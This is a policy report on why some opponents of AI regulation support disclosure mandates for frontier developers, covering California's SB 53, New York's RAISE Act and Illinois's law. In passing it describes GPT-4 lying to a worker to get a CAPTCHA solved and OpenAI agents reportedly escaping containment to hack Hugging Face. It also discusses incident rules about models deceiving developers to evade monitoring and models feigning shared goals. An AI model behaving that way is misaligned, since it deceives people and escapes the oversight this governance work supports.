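# Market-oriented arguments for mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers

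## Background: frontier developers, kinds of disclosure and two kinds of market failure

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A disclosure mandate is a law that requires them to publish certain information about those models or report it to a government office, but lets them build and sell the models without permission. California's mandate, the first in the United States, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Some supporters of disclosure mandates oppose most other AI regulation. Others with similar politics think a mandate is unnecessary or harmful, and many people who worry about AI safety think it is too weak.

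### Frontier developers and what they know

The state laws define frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

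Much of what matters about a model is visible only inside the company that develops it. Before anyone outside has used the model, the developer's staff test whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, and the company decides which results to release. Staff may work for months with models the public has never seen. They know what behaviour they rewarded in training and what they intended by it. They are also likely to be the first to learn that an intruder has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it) or that a model has escaped its test environment.

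Governments are also outsiders to frontier AI development. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The companies hold much of the expertise that would help officials choose. Several developers published safety information before any law required it, but unevenly. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) contrasts Anthropic, which published detailed risk documents, with xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing.

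### Four kinds of disclosure

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. A typical example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which set out levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to stronger security and safeguards as its models reached each one. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and review it yearly. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the response to incidents, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each company chooses its own thresholds and is then legally required to comply with its framework.

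A transparency report, which developers usually call a "system card", covers a single model, while the framework covers a company's whole approach. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Nobody could have learned about this test from using the product. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, no later than its release. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe which tests to run or how long the summaries must be.

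A model specification states how a developer intends its model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from a business building on the model, then the user's. An outsider can use such a document to tell whether a model is malfunctioning or doing what its developer intended. None of the three state laws requires a model specification.

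An incident report is a notice to an authority that a serious safety failure has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" has four branches:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
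- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

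SB 53's reporting threshold is high. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet the threshold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can obtain a lot of information, but only after investigators know there is an incident to ask about.

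Only some of this information reaches the public. Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, with any redactions the law allows. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, as do summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office reports on incidents to the legislature and governor each year, in anonymised and aggregated form. The secrecy allows a company to tell the state about an unrepaired weakness without also telling attackers, but customers, insurers and investors can act only on what is public.

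The company writes its own disclosures, whichever route they take, so an outsider is unlikely to spot a false statement in a framework or an unreported incident. An employee might, which is why lawmakers usually combine disclosure duties with whistleblower protection. They also had in mind a case from May 2024, when, as Tran recounts, OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company, even over facts already public.

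SB 53 forbids contracts and retaliation that stop a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

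### Information asymmetry and externality

Economists call it a market failure when free exchange leaves people worse off than some workable alternative would. Two kinds come up often in arguments about AI disclosure, and they need different remedies.

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows much more than the others. Used cars are the usual example. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half have failing gearboxes and are worth $4,000. Sellers know which cars are sound, but buyers cannot tell, so they offer about $7,000, the average. An owner who would have sold a sound car for $8,000 keeps it instead. Soon only bad cars are left and the price drops to $4,000. Buyers and owners of sound cars miss trades that would have benefited both. A trustworthy inspection report solves this problem by showing buyers which cars are sound.

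An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a man who heats his house with a wood stove may save $300 a winter while the smoke costs his neighbours $500 in closed windows and doctor's visits. Even if he, the firewood merchant and the neighbours all know about the smoke, he will still light the stove because he doesn't bear the $500 cost. An inspection report would not reduce the smoke by itself. It might help the neighbours sue him, pay him to stop, or vote for a smoke ordinance, but the reduction would then come from the lawsuit, the bargain or the ordinance. A single neighbour might well reach a deal with him, but that would be harder for a whole town downwind.

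AI can produce both kinds of market failure. A hospital choosing between two models lacks information if it cannot tell which is more likely to leak patient records. If a stranger misuses a model and causes a town's water system to fail, the harm to the town is an externality, because the town was never a customer and had no say in the matter.

Politicians tend to talk about the second kind of market failure. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", Capitol News Illinois reported. When Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in November 2026, the California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), said the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments. The legislative findings in SB 53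 are mostly about the first kind, including public trust, timely reporting and what companies learn from their own research, and most of what these laws require also addresses the first kind.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois law

California's first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, went much further than disclosure. According to Tran, it would have required outside audits, a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely, and developer liability for catastrophic harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the bill also placed obligations on auditors and on firms supplying computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI alike, and convened a group of experts. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, revised his next bill, which became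 SB 53, to fit the group's recommendations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53 word for word.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers, computing providers, auditors | Outside audits, kill switch | Never in force; would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms |
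| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower rules | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours, an ownership filing and no whistleblower section | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
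| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; ownership filing from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | Same thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours, an ownership filing and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires slightly more than California's law, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement of their ownership and contacts on file, and charges them for the cost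 of running the scheme. This is still disclosure, because a company doesn't need official approval for its model, but it looks a little like registration.

Illinois has the same kind of filing and was the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

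In all three enacted laws, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic facts and report incidents, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to do so. For a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

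Federal law could still override state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but Congress has enacted neither draft.

### Who counts as market-oriented

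In this report, "market-oriented" analysts are those who presume that competition, contracts and lawsuits deal with most risks better than regulators do, and who want the proponent of a new rule to prove the need for it. Libertarians object to state compulsion as such, including a duty to publish. Free-market economists and lawyers are more inclined to ask whether a particular market failure exists, and whether the remedy would do more harm than the failure itself. Deregulation-minded conservatives worry most about what rules do to American industry, especially in competition with China, and many would accept a light federal law if it replaced fifty state ones. CSIS describes the Trump administration's AI policy as mostly following this last approach.

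People who hold these commitments can still support mandatory disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The companies' own positions don't match the philosophy very well either. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 while Anthropic supported it. Tran also names three opponents of SB 1047 who later praised SB 53: Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Ben Brooks, a researcher at Harvard; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who has since joined OpenAI.

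## Why some opponents of AI regulation support a disclosure duty

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. He thinks that the public knows too little about frontier AI to make good decisions about it, that a duty to publish interferes with companies less than other rules would, and that governments need more information before they can tell whether other rules are worth having. The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation and John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute share parts of this case. The three arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and doubt the others.

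### How Dean Ball changed his mind

Ball started writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text came out. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), posted that April on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he described the bill's scenarios as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He was referring to models that break the law on their own and weights that "escape" from data centres. He also objected that the bill would have required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". Ball thought it very hard to guarantee that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool.

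Ball told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that, by the end of the amendment process, he could see a plausible case for the bill. He still found its liability provisions premature and disliked its use of training compute to decide which models to cover. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model". OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ball tried o1 and concluded that superhuman coding and mathematical reasoning were not far off. He told Wiblin that more powerful versions of such models could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without any new architecture.

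Ball also said he changed his position because he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. He still thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. But he took misuse seriously, and he dismissed the idea that the law already deals with it by making terrorists liable for any pandemic they cause.

The reasoning models were evidence about how fast AI was improving, but not evidence that disclosure was the right response. Someone else could have tried o1 and decided that California needed SB 1047 after all. Ball supported disclosure for other reasons. On the Lawfare podcast, just after the veto, he described transparency about safety plans as one of the bill's smarter ideas and good for the industry in general.

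### What developers know and the public does not

In October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed with him about SB 1047, set out what they agreed on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They note that the most advanced research increasingly happens inside a few large companies, which rarely publish it. These companies all say that society should set AI policy through democratic deliberation, but people can't deliberate about systems when they have no idea what the companies are building. The result may be "clueless laws" that do more harm than good, or no law when one would have helped. They conclude that developers should tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, but needn't reveal how they achieved it.

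Free-market analysts may expect a poorly informed legislature to overreact out of fear, while people who worry about catastrophe may expect it to do nothing. Both groups therefore have a reason to support disclosure as a way to keep legislators better informed.

Ball and Kokotajlo also feared that companies might build world-changing systems largely in secret, known only to their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials. They thought this would be inconsistent with republican government. Libertarians may find this the most persuasive part of the article, since it concerns concentrated power. Ball told Wiblin that a similar worry had brought him into the field, and that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us".

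The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had already proposed in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) that AI regulation begin with mandated disclosures.

Buyers lack information too. In a late 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a doctor who wonders whether using an AI model in diagnosis would expose him to a malpractice claim. To decide, the doctor needs good tests of how different models perform at diagnosis, which a law against using AI irresponsibly wouldn't give him. This is the used-car problem again, and Ball is right that an inspection report would help. However, the reports that SB 53 requires are mostly about catastrophic risk. A doctor who read one would learn whether the developer had tested if the model could help with biological weapons, but probably not how often it misreads an X-ray. The state laws therefore serve the voters in Ball's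 argument better than the buyers.

Even for voters, the value of disclosures depends a lot on whether they describe the danger or only the company's procedures. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of SB 53, which expects companies to say what they are doing but doesn't make them prove that it works. Someone who reads a safety framework learns that the company has a threshold for dangerous biological capability and a plan for when a model crosses it, but not whether the plan would stop anyone from misusing that capability. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that companies also publish safety cases, which are reasoned explanations of why a model won't cause a catastrophe, so that outside scientists could look for mistakes.

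A better-informed public might also want more regulation. This is compatible with Ball and Kokotajlo's argument, since they wanted good decisions and left open what those would be. But supporters who expect disclosure to calm the public could be disappointed.

### The least restrictive measure

If the government is going to regulate frontier AI, a market-oriented analyst will want it to take as few decisions as possible away from the companies. A licensing agency decides whether a product may go on sale, and a technical standard determines part of its design. Under a disclosure mandate, a company still chooses what to build, when to release it and what to charge, and it doesn't need official approval. Of these options, disclosure looks like the one to try first.

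Ball's ideal law, in the Hyperdimensional essay, follows this reasoning closely. Frontier companies would have to publish their safety frameworks and model specifications and then keep to them. Nobody in government would approve the documents "unless and until the need is demonstrated". For enforcement, Ball relied on employees, who could report breaches to a federal agency without fear of retaliation. He especially wanted to avoid a central AI regulator. As Wiblin summarises his view, interest groups would capture such a body and use it to protect jobs, and it would do little about catastrophic risk.

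Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds. The law sets no rigid technical requirements and doesn't require approval before release, which leaves companies room to experiment. It also points them to existing national and international standards, so California doesn't have to invent its own. Bailey's point about the pace of change in the American Enterprise Institute report supports the same conclusion, because a rule that names a particular safeguard can go out of date in months, while a duty to describe current practice applies to whatever the company is doing at the time.

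*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) gives two examples of rules that quickly became outdated. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a state-of-the-art reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

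Disclosure laws can go out of date too, because they have to say whom they cover. SB 53 sets its threshold at a fixed amount of computing power. Reason Foundation points out that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power and be exempt from the law, which would still cover older, less efficient models. Ball would prefer to define covered companies by their research spending, which they already track for tax purposes.

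The work a mandate creates for companies depends on what it requires. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule that the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the bureau one email every few months. SB 53 requires a good deal more, but the paperwork is still modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

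This argument is incomplete, because doing nothing would restrict companies even less. Being the least restrictive option counts in a measure's favor only if the measure achieves something, so a libertarian who doubts that disclosure is useful can accept every step of the argument and still oppose the mandate. The argument has to be combined with one of the other two.

The argument also assumes that a disclosure law will remain limited to disclosure, and two federal proposals from 2026 show how easily legislators can add other requirements. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart" backed by strong enforcement powers. The bill combines transparency reports with yearly audits, registration and an emergency authority. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes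 a draft that requires disclosure instead of approval before deployment, but also has licensed auditors judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. That judgment involves how the company should design its product. Supporters of a duty only to publish can't assume that their reasoning also justifies these broader proposals.

Ball's side can reply that the government may intervene anyway. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. If officials improvise such controls whenever a new model alarms them, a company might well prefer a settled duty to publish. But California's law had been in force for five months by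 then and did not prevent the administration from intervening.

### Learning before making other rules

Ball also argues that governments should require disclosure now and put off other rules until they have the evidence. He reasons that nobody knows yet which dangers from AI will turn out to be serious, so a rule that legislators write now may address the wrong one, and it will be hard to undo. Disclosure would help show which further rules, if any, are worth having.

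Ball gave 80,000 Hours an example of what lawmakers might get wrong. Future models may be able to learn new skills while they work. If developers achieve this by giving a model a much longer working memory, regulators could treat it much like today's models. If the model instead updates its own weights, it could change after its developer had tested it, and Ball thinks that would call for quite different rules. He didn't want lawmakers to assume either outcome. He had a similar worry about open-source models, which might spread power widely or might prove to be a mistake. Discouraging them by law now could bring about the concentration of power he feared.

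Ball thinks governments should sometimes act in advance rather than wait. He supports doing so for encryption, because experts are nearly certain that quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption and know what kind to replace it with. He also wants early work on biosecurity and cyberdefence. In Wiblin's summary, transparency and whistleblower protection are also worth adopting early because they help in almost any future.

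Others support disclosure for different reasons. The Reason Foundation wants legislators to base rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. It notes that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so developers' reports have to supply some of the evidence for writing those standards. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, Governor Newsom rejected a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems". Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as an attempt to produce such evidence for later policy.

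The closest parallel from people mainly concerned with safety is *Radical Optionality*. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody can predict what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to become competent to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now while collecting information and hiring people who understand it. Much like Ball, they favor restraint because officials predict technology badly and rules tend to stay in place.

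They would, however, spend far more on preparation than most free-market analysts would like. They say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on it because so much is at stake, even if a given measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. Ball is more doubtful about government institutions, and asks why anyone would extend ageing ones to govern advanced AI when AI is likely to change government itself.

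This disagreement matters for disclosure because someone has to read the reports. Academics and campaigners can study whatever companies publish. Winter and Bullock would send the more sensitive material to a government office, preferably a federal one, because they think most states can't handle it securely or make much use of it. If they are right, California's emergency office may collect a lot of information that it can't interpret. Ball has little confidence in officials, even though his argument depends on their ability to learn from the reports.

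The Reason Foundation supports the California law but has a related worry about its requirement that large developers send the state quarterly risk summaries even if nothing has changed. Unless the state analyses these summaries and shares what it learns, companies may come to treat them as a formality, and "bureaucratic sludge" could bury the few findings that matter. Reason warns that this might push legislators toward heavier regulation. That would be a bad result for market-oriented supporters, because the government would learn nothing about AI from poor reports but might conclude that disclosure had failed and that it should try licensing next.

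Ball's own test is also incomplete. He would allow further controls once somebody had demonstrated the need, but he doesn't say in his essay what would count as a demonstration or who would judge it. Opponents of regulation can therefore always ask for more evidence, while supporters can treat any alarming report as enough.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected that if governments wait until a danger is plain, they might not have rules and staff in place before it does harm. He also thought AI would never stabilize enough for anyone to understand it clearly, so it might be better to pass rules a little early and revise them every year. Ball answered that democratic governments are meant to react to what people want. He added that being 60 or 70 per cent confident in a forecast might justify an investment, but not a policy that affects millions of people.

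### When it pays to wait

Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that frontier AI poses a high risk of some disaster. It can adopt a safety rule that would cost the economy $20 billion. The rule would avert $300 billion of harm if the risk is high and none if it is low.

If the legislature adopts the rule without knowing whether the risk is high, it gains on average 10 per cent of $300 billion, less the $20 billion cost, which is $10 billion. If it could find out first, it would adopt the rule only when the risk was high, and would gain $280 billion one time in ten, or $28 billion on average. The information is worth the difference, $18 billion, because nine times in ten it saves the economy from paying $20 billion for a useless rule. A disclosure mandate that supplied this information would cost a tiny fraction of what the information is worth.

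But the disaster may happen before the legislature learns whether the risk is high. Let *d* be the chance of this if the risk is high. The legislature then adopts the rule too late, so the rule imposes its cost without averting any harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × (300 × (1 − *d*) − 20), or 28 − 30*d*, in billions of dollars. That is more than the $10 billion from acting at once only if *d* is below 60 per cent.

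So far the example assumes that disclosure always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the reports detect a high risk only 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where the risk is low. The legislature acts only after an alarm. If no disaster happens in the meantime, waiting is now worth 80 per cent of $28 billion, minus $1.8 billion for the rules it adopts after false alarms, or $20.6 billion. Waiting is better only if *d* is below 44 per cent. The table shows the results for less accurate reports.

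| Chance that reports reveal a high risk | Chance of a false alarm if risk is low | Value of waiting if no harm comes first | Waiting wins if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $28.0 billion | 60% |
| 80% | 10% | $20.6 billion | 44% |
| 60% | 10% | $15.0 billion | 28% |
| 40% | 10% | $9.4 billion | Never wins |

In the bottom row, the reports miss 60 per cent of real dangers, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance of high risk only from 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent. The rule pays for itself whenever that chance is above about 6.7 per cent ($20 billion divided by $300 billion). The legislature should therefore adopt the rule whatever the reports contain, and has no reason to wait for them.

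The result also depends on how hard the rule is to undo. Suppose the legislature could adopt it now, keep collecting reports, and repeal it if it learned that the risk was low, saving half the cost. Acting now would then be worth $19 billion, and waiting for perfect information would be better only if *d* were below 30 per cent. Ball's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that regulation is hard to reverse. If legislatures were good at repealing bad rules, Wiblin's advice to start early would look much better.

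Ball might also say that $20 billion underestimates the cost of a bad rule, especially one that entrenches a few powerful companies. If the rule cost $40 billion, adopting it without more information would lose $10 billion on average. In that case, waiting for perfect information would be better than either acting now or doing nothing, unless *d* was above about 87 per cent.

Nobody knows the value of *d*. Ball told Wiblin in September 2025 that there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence when models are improving so quickly. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were describing once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The wait would also have to include passing a law and hiring people to enforce it, which Winter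 and Bullock expect to take years.

There is better evidence about the quality of the reports, and it is discouraging. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines a European duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may be part of the reason. California has a similar problem, since the state considered the Hugging Face hack to be below its reporting threshold. Missed alarms like these weaken the case for waiting more than other kinds of error do.

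Clearer definitions and outside checks would help. Winter and Bullock want audits as the next step after disclosure, to examine both whether a company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. In the example, if audits raised from 60 to 80 per cent the chance that reports reveal a high risk, they would add $5.6 billion to the value of waiting, before subtracting the cost of the audits.

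## The joint transparency proposals of 2024 and 2025

In the summer of 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed over SB 1047. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World, announced a federal bill that Ball had co-written to stop states from passing such laws. Kokotajlo wanted Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. He explained in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted the company to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose millions of dollars in shares. OpenAI let him keep the shares after a backlash in May 2024.

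Their reasons overlapped more than their positions did. In August, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) defended SB 1047 largely as a disclosure law. It argued that developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and that the main difference was that they would have to show the public they were keeping those promises. A few days after the veto, Ball, who was already writing something with a friend, told Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* that whistleblower protection and perhaps audits of safety plans might be worth passing separately from the rest of the bill.

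Time magazine published it on 15 October 2024, and the Foundation for American Innovation reprinted it the next day. Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

The article proposes four measures, which could be law or voluntary commitments. Under the first, a company would tell the public when it first found that a model had reached a major new capability. The company's own safety plan would define these capabilities, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. Companies could give notice anonymously through the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The public would hear sooner than it does under SB 53, which keeps reports on internal models confidential.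 But if the notice were anonymous, legislators would learn that somebody had built a dangerous model, and customers and insurers wouldn't know whose it was.

Companies would also publish their training goals, in a model specification or similar document. This would help users recognise malfunctions and let outsiders spot mistakes in the document itself. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought people had a democratic right to know what principles such systems follow. On the podcast, Kokotajlo recalled that Google had secretly instructed its Gemini model to put racially diverse people in pictures even when users hadn't asked for them. He found this merely silly in a weak model, but was much more worried about a future in which everybody relies on an AI whose real instructions only a few people know.

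The third measure is a published safety case for each powerful model, including models in internal use. The company could redact trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document. Kokotajlo thought the safety case for GPT-4 could be one paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to cause a disaster. A much stronger model might need many pages, covering how the company knew that the model wasn't just pretending to share the company's goals. He expected public criticism to raise the standard over time. Some critics accused him of "safety washing", because safety cases in other industries have to meet stricter requirements. They had a point, since a company willing to tolerate complaints could keep publishing one paragraph.

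Ball considered the last measure, whistleblower protection, the only essential one, because his scheme had no government inspectors. The article takes the final version of SB 1047 as its starting point. Ball and Kokotajlo both wanted employees to be able to take confidential material to the government, though not to the public. Kokotajlo said from experience that the most important protection was for the disclosure to be legal, even if the company could still fire the employee.

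The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether companies would respond by pushing out likely whistleblowers. Ball admitted he was making a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really matter at these companies, and that many of them are both honest and too valuable to lose. Labenz also asked what would happen if a company stopped writing training goals and just trained its models to maximise users' ratings. Ball doubted that a publication rule would distort research that much, but a rule that covers only existing documents does let a company avoid disclosure by not writing its goals down.

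### What they conceded and still disputed

Kokotajlo conceded more than Ball, since the proposal requires no official approval or outside inspection and creates no new liability. He told Labenz that he still wanted the government to take some decisions about frontier AI away from the companies. But if lawmakers required only one thing, he wanted it to be transparency, because a better-informed society could regulate more competently later. Ball, who thought the industry should largely govern itself for the next couple of years, accepted that companies might owe the public an account of models they had never sold.

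Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed most about whether to trust the companies. Kokotajlo thought that people racing to beat their competitors would talk themselves into taking too much risk. Ball considered the leading developers fairly responsible. He also suspected that engineers could muddle through alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developer intends. But he wasn't sure, and he conceded that the companies had an incentive to believe this whether or not it was true.

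For this reason, they also disagreed about inspection. Kokotajlo favoured letting an outside body examine models during training. Ball wanted outside checks too, but from private institutions, which he hoped would develop as marine insurance had. He predicted that government inspectors would make sure an AI was polite and miss the serious dangers. Kokotajlo agreed that governments had botched many things and said he supported inspection only because he saw no better option.

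### Covering companies instead of models

The Time article didn't specify how to determine which companies a law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers, whatever the technical properties of their models. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball worked on the paper before he joined the White House. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

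Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released alongside o1 in September 2024. It was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. This is partly because such models improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a training compute threshold doesn't include.

Training compute is also getting harder to measure. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or let a model keep learning after release. Lawmakers would have to decide which of this compute counts. If states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and companies would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold.

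A legislature could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure has the same problem, because a company that must announce a capability when it first observes it can avoid the announcement by testing less. The 2025 paper suggests a partial remedy, in which large developers would regularly report whether they had found major new capabilities and what tests they had run, so that readers could see when a company had done little testing.

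The paper also notes that some risks come from the company as a whole. A spy might steal an algorithm, or a saboteur might get through the hiring process. Two models that are safe separately might be dangerous together. The paper compares AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a sound product risky, and contrasts them with drug makers, whose pills don't change after they leave the factory. Applying rules to companies also spares legislators from defining a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust old ones.

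A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

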